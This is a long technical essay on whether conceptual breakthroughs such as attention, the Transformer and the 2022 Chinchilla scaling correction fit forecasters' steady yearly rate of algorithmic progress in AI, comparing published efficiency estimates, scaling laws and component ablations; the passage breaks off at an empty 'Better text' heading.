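# Whether conceptual breakthroughs in AI fit a steady rate of algorithmic progress

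## The steady efficiency rate and the objection to it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI systems, apart from growth in computing power. Forecasters usually measure it as a yearly multiplier. Each year, better methods make a given amount of computing several times as effective as it was the year before. Progress measured this way compounds, and forecasters can project it forward alongside chip prices and spending.

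Critics of this practice say that a few inventions behind the progress each changed what AI could do, and that nobody could have predicted when any of them would arrive. One is attention, the mechanism at the core of the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. Another is instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. A third is learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answer is better. Most recently, developers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success, to produce models that reason at length before they answer. The strength of this objection depends on what the yearly rate measures and how researchers estimate it.

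### Loss, compute and effective compute

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. All later training, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, is post-training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes.

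The standard score for pre-training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pre-trained model compresses text. He stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

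Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute, and a scaling law is an equation for that regularity. A widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that no model can get below on that text, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite dataset. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations of compute.

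Researchers can use a scaling law to express a method's improvement over an older one in terms of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow under the old method (the reference algorithm) to match what the new method achieves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better model, using new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

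Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain accumulated since some reference date. With 2025 as the reference date, the 2026 model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times its predecessor's, though the company only tripled the number of operations. Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms, or log gains, are often easier to work with because they add. A gain of 3.3 has a base-10 log gain of about 0.52, so two such gains in a row have a total log gain of about 1.04, which is a factor of about 11.

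This accounting is straightforward only if a method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Davidson gives mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, as an example of a method whose gain depends on scale. In his made-up figures, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain from such a method can be stated only for a specific amount of compute.

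### How 231 models became a yearly rate

Most forecasts start from a figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models on three long-established test texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Their method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training data size, which they had for about 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023.

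They then took the scaling law above and replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" versions that grow with the calendar:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\, e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\, e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year therefore counts as having more parameters and data than it actually has. The fitting procedure picks the values of α′ and β′ that best fit the perplexities in the dataset. Since compute is proportional to the product of *N* and *D*, effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′ and doubles every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

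The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given loss was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. Pooling the ten best-fitting variants of the equation gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues applied the trend to the years 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000×. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute rose about 22 billion times. The 22,000× figure deserves some suspicion, and Ho and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. They did not observe a gain that large, or even one of 10,000×, between actual models in their data. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the halving time. Halving every eight months for nine years gives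 about 12,000×, while halving every seven and a half months gives about 22,000×.

This procedure could not have shown that progress was smooth, because its equation assumes it. Ho and colleagues write that "we assume that continued algorithmic progress results in an exponential increase". The only adjustable constants in the time terms are two slopes. If the field had made a single 16-fold improvement every 32 months and nothing in between, the fit would still have returned a halving time of about eight months. Their comparison of around 90 specifications does not settle the matter either, because the versions that let the scaling exponents drift over the years predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version. To estimate the Transformer's contribution, the researchers had to add a separate term. They acknowledge that the model cannot give reliable information about short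 periods or specific innovations.

The 8.4-month figure also covers only pre-training, and Ho and colleagues exclude what they call "post-training enhancements". Of the inventions that critics name, it could therefore reflect only attention, not instruction tuning, human feedback or trained reasoning.

### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

Later estimates try to take in more of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) on one scale, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also publishes in rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then supposed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

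$$C = k \log F + b$$

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, the training recipe stayed the same while compute varied. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

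The estimated rate depends almost entirely on *k*. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a rate of 4× a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models alone imply 20×. The equation also holds *k* fixed over time, so it assumes there are no scale-dependent innovations. The paper acknowledges this assumption, which went untested for lack of data.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen. The post fits a line through the models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The commenter argued that their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for poor methods,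 so almost any successor would look like a large improvement.

Anson Ho, first author of both papers described above, surveyed the field for Epoch AI in 2026 and found error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says it might change from day to day. One reason for the spread is that his own work assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Correcting this assumption might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed for the same capability, while the progress they all shared was only 7.5× over the whole study period.

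| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability, frontier models | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |

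The four estimates measure different things. The 2024 figure measures progress in predicting text, while the MIRI figure includes post-training and tracks laggards as well as leaders. Better data counts as "algorithmic" progress in all four. Official summaries have stayed near the low end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year.

### The rate inside a forecast

A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 shows how such a number does its work. The model estimates when developers could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. For each year *t* it checks whether

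$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

*I* is the money that developers spend on the largest training run, *F* the number of operations that a dollar buys, and *T* the effective compute that transformative AI would require. *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, and apart from a ceiling that slows its growth in the long run, it is simply

$$A_t = 10^{\,r(t - 2022)}$$

The model therefore represents all future invention with *r*. Its baseline value came from image recognition, where earlier work had found gains of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5. The modellers multiplied this by a guess, from an internal poll, at how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI would be. They ran the calculation many times with different values, drawing one *r* for each run and holding it fixed. The forecast therefore includes considerable uncertainty about how high the rate is, but assumes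 that it stays constant. With default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

The choice of *r* matters. If better methods have to supply a 1,000-fold gain, they will take seven and a half years to do so at 2.5× a year and three years at Ho's 10×.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the same multiplication, combining better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into a single growth rate for effective compute of about 10× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× a year and concludes that if a law applies to models above some threshold of training compute, legislators must keep lowering the threshold as methods improve.

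The rate matters even more in models of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, with no growth in hardware. As Davidson explains, many of these models depend heavily on one parameter, which researchers often estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Above a threshold, progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year (a factor of 2.5) and growth in research inputs at 0.86, which gives 1.07 against a threshold of 1. His efficiency figure chiefly measures the compute needed to run models, with training estimates as a cross-check. His model also has a condition on how fast AI takes over research tasks. When he varied all the model's inputs, an explosion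 occurred in 49% of simulations, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

### Five claims in one objection

The objection that breakthroughs do not fit a steady rate combines several claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

1. The innovations were discrete. Ho's review for Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain came from "a tiny handful of algorithmic innovations". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, has much the same history: a huge gain from the Transformer, and one mistake about how to scale it that researchers corrected in 2022. Both rely on the same set of experiments, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

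2. The innovations changed AI qualitatively, and no multiple of the old compute describes the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the two effects as distinct: algorithmic advances make training more efficient, and they "can also enable qualitatively new capabilities". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer a more concrete version. In small training runs they found that improvements to models between 2019 and 2025 were worth 3.7×, against 12× for better data. Yet they think 3.7× is probably the wrong way to value the work on models, because its main contribution was to make much larger amounts of compute usable at all.

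3. The innovations were unpredictable. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, looked at what a forecaster would have got by extending the capability trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The line would have fallen short of the following year's models. It would have fallen only slightly short, though, and they had picked the worst possible date on purpose. An invention can surprise everybody while the score it produces surprises them rather little.

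4. A yearly rate misdescribes the past. If the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports, then some of each year's "algorithmic progress" was developers spending more on an invention they already had. The error can also run the other way. Engineers work hard to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if they merely hold utilisation level, the accounts show growth in compute and no progress in algorithms.

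5. A yearly rate hides the fact that nobody can forecast the next breakthrough. This would matter even if past surprises had averaged out, since the next one might be bigger. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), allows that larger paradigm shifts than the recent ones are possible. Rates do change: Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although that figure mixes better methods with more compute.

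Ho and Greenblatt offer these points as caveats to the yearly rate, which they both still use, and Greenblatt also gives the forecasters' basic reply. He grants that algorithmic progress has been "at least a bit discrete historically" and that the shift to reasoning models made it bumpy. But the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, rose surprisingly smoothly through that shift. New approaches come and go while the trend in results broadly continues, probably because the separate improvements average out, and he sees something similar in other industries. On this view, effective compute misses some nuance but is still a useful baseline.

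The reply mainly addresses unpredictability and the rate's value for forecasting. Anyone who makes it concedes that breakthroughs are discrete. It doesn't answer the claim about qualitative change, because a metric can improve smoothly while AI systems gain new abilities that it doesn't measure. Averaging also depends on having many improvements of modest size. Fifty of them arriving at random will produce a fairly steady total, but if two inventions account for most of the gain, averaging won't smooth it much.

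## Attention and the Transformer

Before 2017, the leading models for translating and predicting text were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries forward information from the tokens so far. At position *t* it computes a new state from the current token *x* and the previous state:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

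The best-established kind of recurrent network was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Its gates control how much of the old state it keeps at each step.

Recurrence causes two problems. The hidden state has a fixed size, so a long text has to fit into as many numbers as a short one. And the network can't compute the state at position 500 until it has computed the state at position 499. Chips for training AI are fast because they do thousands of operations at once, but a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row. Developers can process many texts side by side, but memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues pointed this out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer. Attention had removed the fixed-size bottleneck in 2014, but the step-by-step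 computation remained until the Transformer.

### Attention on top of recurrence

A neural translation system in 2014 typically had two recurrent networks. An encoder turned the source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was holding translation back. Their encoder kept a separate vector *h* for every source word. Before producing word *i* of the translation, their decoder combined those vectors into a weighted sum:

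$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

To set the weights α, a small network scores how well each source word *j* matches the decoder's current state. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because a small change in a score produces a small change in the output, the training that improves the translations also improves the weights, and nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

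Bahdanau and colleagues trained systems with and without attention on the same English–French data and scored them with BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the system with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more. An older, non-neural system still did better overall, at 33.3, but a neural system with attention and longer training slightly outscored it on sentences containing only words the neural systems knew.

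Over the next three years, according to the survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers mostly modified this mechanism or applied it to other tasks. Some of that work came close to the Transformer. Several groups used self-attention, in which the weights relate the words of a text to each other rather than to a translation, for reading comprehension and summarisation, but nearly all of them kept a recurrent network underneath. Other groups replaced recurrence with convolution, which computes each position from a small window of neighbours and can handle all positions at once. But in those networks, connecting two words takes more operations the further apart they are.

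Vaswani and colleagues already had most of the components. They cite earlier work for self-attention, for the goal of parallel training, and for the residual connections and layer normalisation that keep deep networks trainable. Their new step was to build a translation model that used only attention to relate one position to another. This was a bold simplification, but it followed three years of work in that direction.

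### Queries, keys and values

Each layer of the Transformer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. The calculation for one token goes as follows.

1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. All three are vectors.
2. It takes the dot product of this token's query with the key of every token, itself included. A larger result means a better match. It then divides each result by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would push softmax to an extreme where training barely works.
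3. Softmax turns the scores into weights.
4. The network adds up all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the output for this token.

To predict the next word after "The letters from the bank", a model needs the information that the subject is plural. If training has produced a query at "bank" that matches the key of "letters", the value from "letters" gets a large weight, and that information reaches the final position in one step. A recurrent network would have to retain it through three updates of the hidden state, and through many more in a longer sentence.

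For a whole text, the network stacks the queries, keys and values into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* and does everything in a few matrix multiplications:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of a key. The 2017 model ran eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own matrices, so that they could pick up different relationships. Since a weighted sum does not depend on word order, the model also added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark its position.

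None of this depends on the result for the previous token. The whole text is available during training, so the network can process every position at once. When a model has to predict the next token, a mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero so that the model can't copy the answer. The model still generates text one token at a time.

The attention that allows parallel training also compares every token's query with every token's key, so the work in a layer grows with the square of the text's length, whereas in a recurrent layer it grows in proportion to the length. This hardly mattered for the single sentences of 2017, because attention takes fewer operations than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, and the smaller 2017 model had vectors of 512 numbers.

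### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested a base and a big version of the Transformer on two standard translation tasks. The table compares their scores and training compute with those of the strongest earlier systems. GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, which already used attention. ConvS2S was a convolutional network, and "MoE" was a recurrent network with mixture-of-experts layers. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

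| Model | English–German BLEU | Cost (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
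| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The improvement in quality was modest, at two points over the best ensemble in German and half a point in French. (One passage of the paper gives the French score as 41.0, which would put it just behind the ensembles.) Bahdanau's attention had added nine points in 2014, though from a much lower base. The drop in training compute was far more striking. The base model trained in 12 hours on eight chips and the big one in three and a half days.

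### Why estimates of the gain differ

Most estimates of the Transformer's worth before 2025 fall between 7× and 61×. They disagree mainly because they compare it with different things.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) give the highest estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By their figures, the Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than an LSTM translation system from 2014 and 9 times less than GNMT from 2016. The 2014 system had no attention, so the 61× figure covers three years of translation research, including Bahdanau's contribution. The 9× figure is a fairer measure of the 2017 paper's advance.

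In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) took their estimate of 20–50× from the 2017 table of training compute. The lower end compares the base Transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ratio of 23. They describe this as an English–French result, but the figure is for English–German. The error matters because the base Transformer scored below every other system in the table on English–French. The upper end compares the big Transformer with the English–French ConvS2S ensemble, a ratio of 52.

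Both ratios compare one Transformer with an ensemble, and ensembling is a compute-intensive way to improve quality. The ConvS2S ensemble used eight times as much training compute as a single ConvS2S model and gained about one BLEU point. Against the best single older model, the ratio is about 6 for German (with the base Transformer) and 5 for French (with the big one). Those figures are too low, since the Transformer also scored more than a point higher in each case. The same table therefore gives ratios from 5× to 50×, depending on which models are compared.

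Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training compute figures in the table by multiplying training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed. For the big model, that is 3.5 days × 8 chips × 9.5 trillion operations a second, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This method overstates the operations performed by a network that leaves its chips half idle. Recurrent networks tend to do that, so part of the measured gain may be better use of hardware and not fewer operations.

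Ho and colleagues got the lowest figure, 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. Their 2024 data on text prediction covered 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent. They added a term that lowers the Transformer's loss by a constant percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with extra compute that an older design would need about seven times as much compute to match this improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of their 22,000× total gain over nine years, or nearly two years of average progress.

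Their method could hardly have found a gain that grows with scale, because it assumes the same percentage advantage for small and large models. The estimate rises only from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. They also didn't control for the length of text each model could draw on, which matters a good deal. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predict the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers do but fall behind on later ones, so a test on short passages will make the Transformer look less valuable.

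None of these figures includes the growth in compute that parallel training made possible, a gap that Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

### The scaling experiment

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested directly whether the gain depends on scale. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

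For the LSTM, they followed a strong recipe from 2017 and left out later variants, since they wanted to know what a developer could have used before the Transformer. They used one layer because two did worse at every size they tried. They also trained without dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, after finding that it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

They then took the best loss at each level of compute *C*, subtracted 1.9 as the loss no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to each series:

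$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α, which measures how fast loss falls with more compute, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer without its main post-2017 refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference comes from the architecture.

Because the exponents differ, the gain depends on scale. Setting the two losses equal shows that it grows as

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

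where *C* is the Transformer's compute, α_T its exponent and α_L the LSTM's. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. At an easy target, a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a harder target of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much.

Extrapolating the curves gives a gain of about 77× at the compute typical of 2017 and 352× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023. The 352× applies to Transformers as developers scaled them before 2022, when correcting the balance between parameters and data added a further 3.7×. With smaller changes included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, and the switch from LSTM to Transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Earlier write-ups by Epoch AI and Forethought give totals above 20,000× because they used a previous version of the paper and extrapolated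 to more compute.

| Estimate | Older method | Measured on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | LSTM without attention, 2014 | Translation | 61× |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, 2016 | Translation | 9× |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Convolutional ensembles, 2017 | Translation | 20–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | All non-Transformers in their data | Text prediction | 7.2× (3.3–45.7×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, small experiments | Text prediction | 7.9× and 29× |
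| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated to 2017 compute | Text prediction | 77× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Text prediction | 352× |

These rows agree less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues present their 77× as close to a 60× estimate from Ho and colleagues, but the 60× figure appears to be Hernandez and Brown's 61×, which Ho and colleagues only quote. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is about a tenth of 77×.

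A gain of this kind is modest at first. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers with little compute could overlook such an invention, or even find that it makes results worse. But Forethought argues that with the compute of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. If so, the Transformer could have arrived a few years earlier or later, but rising compute made the field less and less likely to miss it.

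### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond them. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic plot may not stay straight that far.

A small error in the slope also produces a larger error in the estimate over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360× ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and the 2022 scaling correction made up most of the total throughout. The finding that a couple of changes dominate is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 352×.

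Some outside evidence supports a difference in slope. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. It found the same unavoidable loss for both designs, which makes it more reasonable to subtract 1.9 from both curves. But Gundlach and colleagues also list several studies in which changing the architecture hardly altered the exponent.

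The effect of tuning is harder to settle. The researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) as carefully for the LSTMs as for the Transformers, but they took most of the other LSTM settings from the 2017 recipe. They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale Transformers. A single setting can matter a lot, as dropout did, and the researchers accept that a thorough search might narrow the gap or change the slope.

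The sequences were short, at 128 tokens. LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so longer sequences would probably have widened the gap. But the LSTM's training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may itself have widened the gap by keeping the LSTM from learning longer connections it could have handled.

Later work on recurrence makes it less clear what the 352× measures. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that can be trained in parallel. Their 672 training runs used models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, a range that includes the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute. Some features of the study may have favored xLSTM. Some of the researchers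 work at NXAI, the company behind it, their Transformer followed the 2023 design of Llama 2, and they trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, long enough for the quadratic growth of attention's compute to start to matter. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence itself makes a model need several hundred times as much compute.

The large gains are measured against the LSTM as it stood in 2017. Without the Transformer, researchers would presumably have kept working on recurrent networks, and some of the 352× gain might have come from other methods, though nobody can say how much or how soon.

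## Improvements to pre-training after the Transformer

Since 2017, pre-training has improved without anyone replacing the basic architecture. Public evidence suggests that most of the progress came from small refinements and better training text, plus one larger correction in 2022. It is less clear whether this holds inside the leading companies, which report bigger gains than outsiders can find.

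### Dividing compute between model and data

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters (*N*) and more training tokens (*D*). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase on a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct their rule as

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

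where *C* is training compute. With ten times as much compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. This is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

Later researchers traced the error to several features of the 2020 experiments. The models were small, and the parameter counts left out the embedding table, which gives each token its first vector. The experiments also used the same warm-up, an initial period of smaller weight updates, for short and long runs.

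At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. According to the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the shortage of data adds 0.43 to the loss, while the limited size of the model adds only 0.09. The best division of compute under the same law is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the total addition from 0.53 to 0.43. A developer using this division could have matched the old rule's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

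The gain depends heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 1.9× at 10²¹ and about 18× at 10²⁴. The two rules nearly agree at the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, which helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. Steven Byrnes adds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that finding the mistake took many very expensive training runs, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

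Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the correction produced a gain of 2–4×, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.7×. Both estimates are somewhat hypothetical. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly and then switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used.

The correction was a discrete event, but it was not equally likely to happen at any time. As training runs grew, the mistake became more expensive and checking for it became more worthwhile.

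### Testing one component at a time

Developers also changed many parts of the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes by putting older components back into a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Older version → newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
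| Position encoding (how the model marks word order) | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation (rescaling of each token's vector) | After each sublayer → before it | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several common versions | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |

Some of this progress predates 2017, since the original Transformer already used Adam, and the researchers found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW. They didn't test mixture-of-experts, but estimated from other people's results that it gives a gain of at most 2×.

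Forecasters who multiply such gains together will overestimate the total. When the researchers put back four older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate losses gives 3.55. With the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

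Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Likewise, an old component may hurt performance more in a modern Transformer than it did among the parts it was designed to work with. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because fitting curves across many model sizes gives 1.33×, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×.

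A second set of tests found a similar total gain with a larger model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes these tests, which Sanderson and colleagues' group ran on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention on a chip) together gave a 3.5× gain. But layer normalisation was already in the 2017 Transformer, and FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so algorithmic progress since 2017 accounts for less than the full 3.5×.

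Both sets of tests would miss changes that matter mainly in large models. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory that attention needs. Josephson reports no gain from it in training a small model, where memory is plentiful, but developers of large models adopted it widely. Other changes make training less likely to break down, but a researcher won't notice that benefit in a run that would have finished without them.

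### Better text

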